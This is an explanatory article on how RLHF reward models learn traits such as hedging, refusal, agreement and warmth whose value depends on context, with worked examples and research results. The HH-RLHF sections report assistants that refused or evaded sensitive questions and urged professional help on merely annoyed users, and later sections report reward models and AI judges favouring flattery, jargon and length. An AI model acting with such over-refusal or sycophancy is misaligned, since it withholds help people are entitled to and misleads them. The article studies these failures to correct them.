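# Hedging, Refusal, Agreement and Warmth in Preference Data: How Reward Models Learn Traits That Are Wanted in One Context and Harmful in Another

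## How preference labels become a reward, and when a trait's value depends on context

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but doesn't yet make it an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions of the same kind, because web pages do both. Developers turn the model into an assistant through further training, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, or another model, reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each choice is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of labels to score any reply, and developers then train the assistant to write replies that score well.

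Comparisons work well for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact. They work poorly for caveats, refusals, agreement and comfort, which may be right in one conversation and harmful in the next, because a label records only which reply the rater preferred. A reward model may learn when raters want a trait or only how often they want it, and an assistant trained with that model will behave very differently in the two cases.

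### From a comparison to a policy

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example replies, and the team trained the model to reproduce them word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the reward model learned from between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model towards replies that the reward model scored highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places this recipe within a longer sequence that now also includes reinforcement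 learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training is still the main influence on a model's style and manner, and hedging, refusal, agreement and warmth are largely traits of that kind.

Most reward models assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is then

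P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give the first reply a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first reply wins.

To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model and fit it with a new last layer that outputs a single number after the model has read the prompt and the reply together. They then adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one label, the quantity to minimise is

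loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. It shrinks towards zero as the chosen reply's score rises above the rejected one's, and grows without limit as it falls further below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes fitting the reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. This description is helpful because one can solve the regression by hand if the reward is simple enough.

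The loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every reply's score doesn't change it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that any part of the score that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels. A reward model may detect that a question is hard or that a user is distressed, but this can lower the loss only if it changes how the model scores some feature of the reply.

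The label also leaves out how much better the preferred response was. Meta tried to recover this information for Llama 2 by adding a margin to the loss that was larger when the rater's preference was stronger. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank at larger scale.

The reward model then takes the raters' place. The policy, which is the language model in training viewed as a rule for producing replies, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In InstructGPT the policy maximises, on average,

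r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives reply y, π₀ is the same probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the price of drifting away from that start. No rater looks at these replies during the update. If the score contains a mistaken penalty on caveats, the policy will drop caveats.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. A language model can also be used as a judge. It is given instructions, a prompt and two replies, and it picks the better reply, which makes it a cheap source of labels. Neither method solves the problem that a trait's value depends on context. DPO still has an implicit reward, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points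 out that it therefore inherits the problem of combining preferences that differ across contexts or groups.

### Traits without a fixed value

A context-dependent trait makes a reply better in some contexts and worse in others. A forecast of next year's house prices needs hedging, but the boiling point of water at sea level doesn't. Refusal is right when someone asks for help poisoning a neighbour and silly when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process. A reply should agree with a user who says that seven eights are 56 and correct one who says 54. For warmth, Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while the other first acknowledges the stress. Most people in that state would want the second. The same sympathy is padding in a reply about a unit conversion, and soothing words could do real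 harm to someone who describes chest pain and hopes to hear that it's nothing.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A value judgment is basic if the person making it means it to hold in every conceivable circumstance, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues think that many preference queries, perhaps most, call for non-basic judgments. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on the country. They suggest that this helps explain why raters agree with one another only about 65% of the time in some datasets. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 73% of the time.

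Their formal version of the idea keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but conditions on the user's intent, i, instead of the prompt. The probability of preferring reply A to reply B is σ(u(i, A) − u(i, B)), where u(i, A) is the utility of reply A given that intent. The prompt only partly describes the intent, so a rater guesses the rest and judges for the user they have imagined. The label "reply A is better" therefore means "reply A is better for the sort of person I took this to be", but the dataset doesn't record what sort of person the rater had in mind.

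The judgment "hedged replies are better" is not basic, because a single settled question is a counterexample. Something like "a reply should sound as sure as the evidence warrants" is a much better candidate for a basic judgment, and it implies hedging when the evidence is weak and plainness when it is strong. A good reward model would have to learn something close to this second judgment from labels that contain neither judgment.

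### One weight for hedging, or two

A small example shows how that recovery can fail. Suppose every comparison pairs two replies that are identical except that one hedges. Of the questions, 30% are uncertain, meaning that the evidence leaves the answer open, and 70% are settled. Raters choose the fitting reply 80% of the time: the hedged one for an uncertain question, the plain one for a settled question. Hedged replies then win

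0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

of all comparisons. Now fit the simplest possible reward, a single weight w that a reply receives if it hedges. The score gap between the hedged and the plain reply is w on every question, so the average loss is −0.38 ln σ(w) − 0.62 ln σ(−w). This is smallest where σ(w) = 0.38, which gives

w = ln(0.38 / 0.62) = −0.49.

The reward now penalises hedging on every question, including the uncertain ones, where four in five raters preferred it. This happens only because settled questions are more common, not because anyone in the example dislikes hedging.

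With a separate weight for each kind of question, the same calculation gives ln(0.8 / 0.2) = +1.39 for uncertain questions and −1.39 for settled ones. The fixed rule, which always prefers the plain reply, predicts 62% of the labels. The context-sensitive rule predicts 80%, and no rule can do better because the raters make mistakes one time in five.

Changing the mix of questions, and nothing about the raters, changes the fixed weight:

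| Share of uncertain questions | Comparisons won by the hedged reply | Fixed weight for hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | −1.05 |
| 30% | 38% | −0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | +0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | +1.05 |

At 60% the sign flips, and raters with the same standards produce a reward that favours hedging about the boiling point of water. So whoever chooses the prompts for a preference dataset also chooses, perhaps without noticing, whether a fixed-weight reward favours or penalises a trait.

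Researchers do fit such fixed weights to real data, but they use them to describe the data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a language model to mark how the two replies in each of 15,000 comparisons differed on features such as assertiveness, then used logistic regression to estimate one effect for each feature. Each effect is an average over the prompts in the dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring the personality traits that preference data encourage, shows how much such averages can vary between datasets. On a scale where positive values mean that raters favoured the trait, the measured preference for politer replies was 0.14 in one dataset, 0.15 in another, and only 0.01 in votes from a public chatbot arena. A preference for politeness measured in one dataset therefore may not hold in others. The three datasets differ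 in their raters as well as their prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

A real reward model isn't stuck with one weight. It reads the prompt along with the reply, and nothing in the Bradley-Terry model stops it from learning both weights at once. Let u be 1 for an uncertain question and 0 for a settled one, let h be 1 for a hedged reply and 0 for a plain one, and write the score as

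r = a·u + b·h + d·u·h.

The first term is the same for both replies, so it cancels, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's argument requires. The labels in the example determine the other two, b = −1.39 and d = +2.77. All the information about context that the reward model needs is in d, the interaction between the question and the trait.

How much a reward model's accuracy improves when it learns the interaction d depends on the share of uncertain questions in the data. With 30% uncertain questions, the interaction raises accuracy from 62% to 80%, and a capable model should learn it. With only 5%, "never hedge" predicts 77% of the labels, compared with 80% for the full rule. A model that learns only "never hedge" then scores nearly as well on any test drawn from the same data, even though it prefers the wrong reply on every uncertain question.

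### Why a reward model gets a trait wrong

The example suggests separating three causes of failure: hidden context, ignored context and biased labels. They can produce the same misbehaviour in the finished assistant, but they require different fixes.

Hidden context is anything that affected the label but is missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, who introduced the term into this literature, imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students in the United States apply to college. The company asks its users which replies they find helpful. Most come from well-off families and prefer replies that don't spend time on the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Family income shaped those choices, but the reward model sees only the question and the reply, so it learns to mark down information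 about the grant for everyone. The majority gains a little and the poorer students lose something they needed. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove what a reward model converges to in such cases.)

In the hedging example, hiding the context means removing u. The best available weight is then −0.49, and neither a larger model nor more labels of the same kind can raise the 62% ceiling. The fix is to add the missing fact to the input.

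That repair works only if the rater also knew the fact. InstructGPT's raters often didn't know how a reply would be used. Ouyang and colleagues note that toxic text does harm in a public chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. They first asked raters to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about eventual use. If a rater guessed at the purpose, the label reflects the guess, and attaching the true purpose afterwards would teach the reward model a false association. Someone who knows what the reply is for has to make the comparison again.

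A reward model ignores context when something in the input should change the score but doesn't. The clearest evidence comes from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark in which the prompt alone settles which reply is best. For each task, language models wrote four replies that differed in features such as formality, length and technicality, then wrote four prompts that each made a different reply the right choice. In one set, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition goes with a terse, formal reply, and a request for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop goes with a chatty one. The best of 24 reward models scored the fitting reply higher in 69.97% of pairs (chance is 50%) and ranked it first of four 49.27% of the time (chance is 25%).

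So the models do use the prompt, but much less than they could. The benchmark is limited as evidence here because language models wrote the material, people checked only a sampled fifth of it, and the traits are matters of style, with outright refusals filtered out. But hidden context can't be the main explanation for the errors, since the prompts state what the user wants. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, blame the usual training, which widens the gap between chosen and rejected replies while overlooking the prompts behind them. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the reply and a part that also depends on the prompt. The fixed −0.49 consists entirely of the first part. The natural remedy here is better training data, especially pairs in which the same reply wins under one prompt and loses under another.

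Biased labels favour a trait even where it harms the user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard instance: a rater may reward confidence although the answer is wrong. Change the hedging example accordingly. Raters judge settled questions as before, but on uncertain ones they now pick the confident reply 70% of the time, because it sounds more expert. Give the reward model the full context, with every question correctly marked as settled or uncertain, and let it learn the interaction perfectly. Its weight for hedging on uncertain questions comes out as

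ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85.

The context-sensitive reward fits the labels accurately, and so it penalises hedging where hedging is needed. Testing it on held-out labels would not reveal the problem. It agrees with 77% of them, as does the crude rule against all hedging, because the two now prefer the same reply on every question. Under this loss, the best-fitting score gap within any context is the log odds of the raters' choices in that context. If most raters there choose the harmful reply, the gap has the wrong sign, and describing the context more finely only reproduces their error more precisely. Correcting the error requires information from outside these labels, such as a record of which answers turned out to be true, or judgements from raters working under different instructions.

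Siththaranjan and colleagues would count some of this as hidden context too, since their definition is broad enough to treat a rater's irrationality as an unseen variable. That is convenient mathematically, but it obscures a distinction that is useful for repairing a reward model. A developer can often find out what a user's purpose was, but can't find out which labels were mistakes without some independent idea of the right answer.

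The cause of a real failure isn't always clear. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, listed the factors involved, and put complete obliteration last among the likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned to favour hedging. That account fits two of the causes. If raters applied the instruction so strictly that they preferred hedged replies even when the question was straightforward, the labels were biased. If they rewarded hedging only where it was appropriate and the reward model favoured it for every question, the model ignored context that was in the prompt. The team expected that adversarial data collection, in which people look for inputs the model handles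 badly, could greatly reduce the behaviour. It probably would in the second case, but in the first, the same raters following the same instructions would prefer hedged replies to the new questions too.

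## Helpful and harmless labels trained into one reward model

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic built a preference dataset now known as HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". Labels from people who wanted help favour replies that answer, while labels from people who were trying to provoke bad behaviour favour replies that refuse. Anthropic trained a single reward model on both, and some of the resulting assistants were far too cautious. HH-RLHF is now a common example of hidden context, but an imperfect one, because it is usually clear from the prompt which standard the rater was applying.

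### Picking the better reply, or the worse one

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used preference data from crowdworkers who held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn, they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, workers brought any text-based task they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to draw harmful output from the model (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply, and training then treated the other reply as the preferred one. Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

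The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds, with better models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming ones. The team dropped pairs on which the worker expressed the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally.

The helpful and harmless labels conflict so sharply that a reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on a mixture could do well on both, especially if it was large. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that the models may in effect classify the request first and then score the reply based on that classification. This is the interaction term from the hedging example, with harmful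 requests in place of uncertain questions and refusal in place of hedging.

### Where the evasiveness came from

The larger reward models could evidently use the context, but many of the early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and a policy only has to recognise harmful requests to use it, whereas helpfulness takes more learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy's scores on red-teaming prompts rose to the extreme upper end of the scores in the comparison data, while its scores on ordinary prompts stayed well within the usual range.

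This was made worse because workers always continued from the more harmful reply. Conversations deteriorated, and the data contained almost no examples of a good response to a harmful request after the first turn. The team had hoped for an assistant that would act like a hostage negotiator, explaining what is wrong with a request and perhaps talking the person out of it. A model trained on their labels could learn what to avoid but very little about what to do instead. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

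Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that their assistant had often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. The labels were therefore biased, at least if one agrees with the researchers that a refusal with reasons is better than an evasive reply. When they compared their new models, they told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

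The two diagnoses are compatible, because if the labels reward any refusal of a harmful request, a heavily optimised policy will learn the simplest refusal. Neither quite explains why the policy also became cautious with users who were merely annoyed. The reward model may have misjudged borderline prompts, or the policy may have overgeneralised from the many prompts where refusing was rewarded, and it's hard to tell which from the scores alone.

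### What a reward model learns when the context is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse reward learning when the model has no information about which standard a rater used. In their analysis, u(a, z) is the utility of reply a in context z, where z might be the rater's identity or instructions. The rater picks the reply with the higher utility given z, or either reply with equal probability if they tie. The reward model isn't given z, so it must assign each reply a single score, û(a). The data provide only p(a, b), the share of comparisons with b that a wins, averaged over the contexts.

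Bradley-Terry training provably ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reply's score is zero, which means that for every reply a

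Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other replies c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. Now suppose that a had a higher Borda count than b but no higher score. Its predicted wins could not then exceed b's, although its actual wins do, so the equation could not hold for both replies.

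Suppose a request is usually innocent but occasionally dangerous, and a model can reply with a full answer F, a partial answer P that leaves out the risky details, or a refusal R. Suppose also that 60% of raters are thinking of ordinary users and 40% are thinking of misuse.

| Reply | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average win rate | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, full answer | 1 | −5 | 0.60 | −1.40 |
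| P, partial answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| R, refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The majority ranks the replies F, P, R and the minority ranks them R, P, F, so every pair splits 60 to 40. Borda count ranks F first, but expected utility ranks it last, well behind P. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these labels gives F a score of +0.27, P 0 and R −0.27, and a policy trained on those scores would move towards F, the full answer. The labels would be the same if the minority's utility for F were −500 instead of −5.

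Those scores don't even reproduce the labels. They imply that F beats P 57% of the time and beats R 63% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for both. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when Bradley-Terry training can't match the data, it settles on the closest preferences the model can express, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Being close to the labels helps little here because the labels never recorded how bad F would be.

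Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks replies the same way as expected utility if the context adds independent random variation, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution, to every reply's utility. Lapses of attention might work roughly like this. In the example, however, F is worth 2.4 more than its average to one group and 3.6 less to the other, while P's value stays within 0.18 of its average. A context-dependent trait will nearly always break the condition, because a change of context affects the value of replies with the trait much more than the value of replies without it.

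Borda count can rank replies wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair, so majority rule doesn't explain all of these failures. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value reply A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Reply B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and reply C is worth 2 to everyone. The expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair most raters pick the reply with the higher expected utility. Borda count still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, which outweighs B's loss to A. The ranking of two good replies can therefore depend on which poor ones the developer included.

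No other way of processing the labels can guarantee the right ranking. For example, reply A might be worth 0 to everyone. In one population, reply B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so it averages +1. In a second population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it averages −1. Half the raters in each population prefer B, so the labels split 50–50 however much data one collects. Any fixed procedure therefore returns the same ranking for both populations and gets one of them wrong.

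Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the cautious 40% in the first example pretend to prefer P to R, P's average win rate rises to 0.70, above F's 0.60. They give up any chance of the refusal they wanted but avoid the full answer they feared. Measured by expected utility, the whole group also does better on average, though a developer could hardly count on lies having that effect.

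Real raters are less decisive than this analysis assumes, and how consistently they choose reflects how strong their preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models each person's choices with a Bradley-Terry model based on that person's own utilities, so mild preferences produce inconsistent choices and strong ones produce consistent choices. If the raters of F, P and R behave this way, with the utilities in the table as their scores, the average win rates become 0.62 for P, 0.50 for R and 0.39 for F, which matches the order of expected utility. The minority's strong aversion to F now affects the ranking, because the majority chooses F over P only slightly more than half the time. If every utility were multiplied by ten, nearly all the choices would be consistent and F would rank first again.

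Gölz and colleagues also define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how decisive people are. For standard RLHF, the distortion is at least about β when β is large. If the policy must also stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in a head-to-head vote, keeps the distortion to about β/2, and no method can do better when each person supplies one comparison. These are worst cases, and the ratio may be much lower on an ordinary dataset.

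### Hiding the context on purpose

To test the theory on language models, Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original HH-RLHF labels. Red-teaming prompts look so different from ordinary ones that the models scored responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and the rest by helpfulness, much as Bai and colleagues had suspected. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied. Where GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers. The results that follow therefore come from a version of HH-RLHF in which the researchers had deliberately hidden the context.

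They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, as the reward model. Their safety test used 187 adversarial prompts, each with one safe and one harmful reply. The model trained only on helpfulness labels ranked the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. On a separate test of ordinary helpfulness, the three models agreed with human raters 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time, respectively. The harmlessness model scored near chance on this test, while Bai and colleagues saw worse-than-chance scores, probably because GPT-3.5 had also applied the harmlessness standard to innocent requests, where it is a poor guide to which reply is better.

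The combined model therefore kept most of the helpfulness and lost much of the safety. This is the expected result of averaging win rates, because a harmful reply to a harmful request is usually more useful than a refusal. Some of the loss may come from GPT-3.5's labelling errors. The team tested how reward models rank replies but did not go on to train an assistant, so 25.1% isn't a rate of harmful behaviour. The results also come from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

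### A spread of scores instead of one number

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a whole distribution of possible utilities for each reply, meant to cover the contexts it can't see. In the simpler version it outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

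where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as before. A reply that wins and loses in ways its text doesn't explain can receive a large s. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utility values, so it can represent two opposed camps, which a single bell curve can't. In both versions the spread stands for missing context, and more data need not shrink it.

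One use of the spread is to measure how much context a dataset is missing. The researchers compute

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²]),

the share of the variation in utility that the visible text accounts for. For the mean-and-variance model it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combination. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both correctly single out the combined data, but 0.53 is the worst figure for one version and the middle figure for the other, so a single r² means little without a comparison from the same method.

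The other use is a risk-averse score, which the researchers set at the 1st percentile of a reply's distribution, or μ − 2.33s if the distribution is normal. A contested reply therefore needs a very high average score to beat an uncontested one. All the reward models below learned from the combined labels.

| Reward model | Harmful reply ranked higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
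| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version cut the harmful rankings from 25.1% of prompts (47) to 13.4% (25) and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Both versions did worse than the standard model when replies were scored by the mean of the learned distribution, so the whole gain came from scoring them by the low end of that distribution. The 13.4% rate was still well above the 3.7% achieved with harmlessness labels alone.

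### Knowing that raters conflict, and knowing why

Distributional models seem to detect conflict in ordinary data too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several human raters per pair and found substantive disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even after training on every rater's label. The paper's distributional models were better at telling contested pairs from uncontested ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Refusals were a common source of disagreement. In 20% of the disagreements analysed in one dataset, raters disagreed about which of two refusals was better, much like the choice between a dodge and a refusal with reasons.

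But a split vote can have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous binary labels on a pair can't distinguish lasting disagreement between raters from raters who waver, or from indifferent raters who were forced to choose. Asking the same people twice separates the first two. If 60% of raters firmly prefer F to R and 40% firmly prefer R, two different raters disagree 48% of the time and nobody changes their own answer. If instead every rater picks F with probability 0.6, two different raters still disagree 48% of the time, but each rater also changes their own answer 48% of the time. Detecting indifference requires letting raters abstain. The paper checks this only on simulated data, but the advice is easy to follow because a small sample of repeated questions would be enough.

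The spread is also hard to determine. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the mean-and-variance model predicts the same preferences if one adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change affects r² or the order of the risk-averse scores. But chat data compare only replies to the same prompt, so one can also shift the means by a different amount for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences, and that does change r².

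The example with F, P and R has a more troubling ambiguity, because its labels do not determine whether F or R has the wide spread. If a set of distributions fits the labels and gives F the wide spread, exchanging the distributions of F and R and reversing the sign of every utility produces a set that fits equally well but gives R the wide spread. The risk-averse score then penalises the refusal and may well choose the full answer. Comparisons with other replies can resolve the ambiguity, and presumably did so often enough to help in the experiment, but they are not guaranteed to.

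Fang and colleagues remove much of the uncertainty by adding two yes-or-no labels for each reply, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar of quality. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a reply clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its score must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar 98% of the time instead, the standard deviation is only about 0.5. Their method beat the alternatives they tried on four datasets with contested labels. However, they took the extra labels from other reward models and language-model judges, so the labels will not reflect any context those models miss.

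Even a perfectly measured spread doesn't show which context applies. If the reward model had the true utilities in the example, the risk-averse score would be −5 for F, 0.5 for P and 0 for R. It would therefore select P, the partial answer, which happens to be the best choice on average, but it would do so for everyone, including someone with a plainly innocent purpose who needed the full answer. Always preparing for the worst context can itself produce over-refusal, and the experiment was poorly designed to detect this. One of its tests used adversarial prompts and the other used mostly ordinary requests, so requests that sound dangerous but aren't would have had little effect on the results.

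Two later methods try to infer the context. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation of raters, with weights that depend on the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices. Both depend on information that the F, P and R labels lack. Weights that depend only on the prompt will be the same for an innocent user and a malicious one who send the same prompt. A few earlier choices may show what a person likes without showing what they intend to do with the answer.

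## What reward models learn about style, flattery and vagueness

In the HH-RLHF case, researchers knew in advance which trait to look at. A reward model may also favour traits that are easier to miss, such as lists, technical vocabulary or a compliment on the user's question. To find these preferences so that they can be corrected, researchers change one trait of a reply and check whether its score changes, or search a preference dataset for traits that distinguish the winning replies. A developer who finds that a model overrates jargon will want to penalise jargon, but a penalty that applies everywhere may be as insensitive to context as the original preference.

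### Rewriting a reply twice

Comparing the average scores of flattering and plain replies doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, because flattering replies may also be longer or better spelled. Researchers can ask a language model to change only the flattery in each reply, but models tend to tidy up other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then having OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of the first letter.

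Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the rewrite to restore the original trait, then comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero, as it should be. They prove that the method gives the right average effect if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they shift the score by the same amount whether or not the trait is present.

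*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double rewrite to five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (validating the user's view and echoing their language) and vagueness (making many broad statements instead of a few specific ones). For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote each answer to add the trait, and rewrote it again to remove the trait. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. The judges were crowdworkers for every trait except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions were about research on language processing.

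For pair i, let m(i) be 1 if the model prefers the version with the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let h(i) be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ m(i), and miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m(i) − h(i)|.

Skew is how often the model picks the version with the trait, and the ideal value is whatever the human figure happens to be. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority disagree. (The word has nothing to do here with stated confidence.)

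### Where models and people disagreed

The team tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data. Averaged over the five traits, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. They picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so the models conflicted with the human majority in only 12.6% of those cases. On jargon and vagueness, the conflict rate exceeded 50%.

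Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. A reward model can therefore choose flattery about as often as people do but in different cases, and comparing only the average rates would miss this disagreement.

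The human votes are an unreliable standard for flattery, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3, after dropping ties and three-way splits. Agreement was 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length. Three people tossing coins would score 75%, or a little less if some of them could also answer "tie". The raters evidently agreed little about flattery, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with their majority. Agreement was higher for lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), but the vagueness raters were the researchers, who knew what the study was about. The vagueness rewrites may also have changed more than vagueness. In the team's printed example, the vague reply is a list of labelled headings and the specific one is in paragraphs, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for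 lists.

The team examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to see where the preferences came from. When only one of the two replies was a list, the list was labelled the preferred reply 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the traits had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers conclude that training can turn small imbalances in the labels into much stronger preferences.

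There is a simpler explanation for jargon. The models chose it in 47.5% of the test pairs, which is no higher than the rate in the training labels. The test queries were single-sentence questions from the public, and jargon may have suited fewer of them than of the training prompts. A reward model that had learned one fixed weight for jargon from the training prompts would then overrate it on the test queries, without amplifying the preference in the labels.

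### A repair that always penalises the trait

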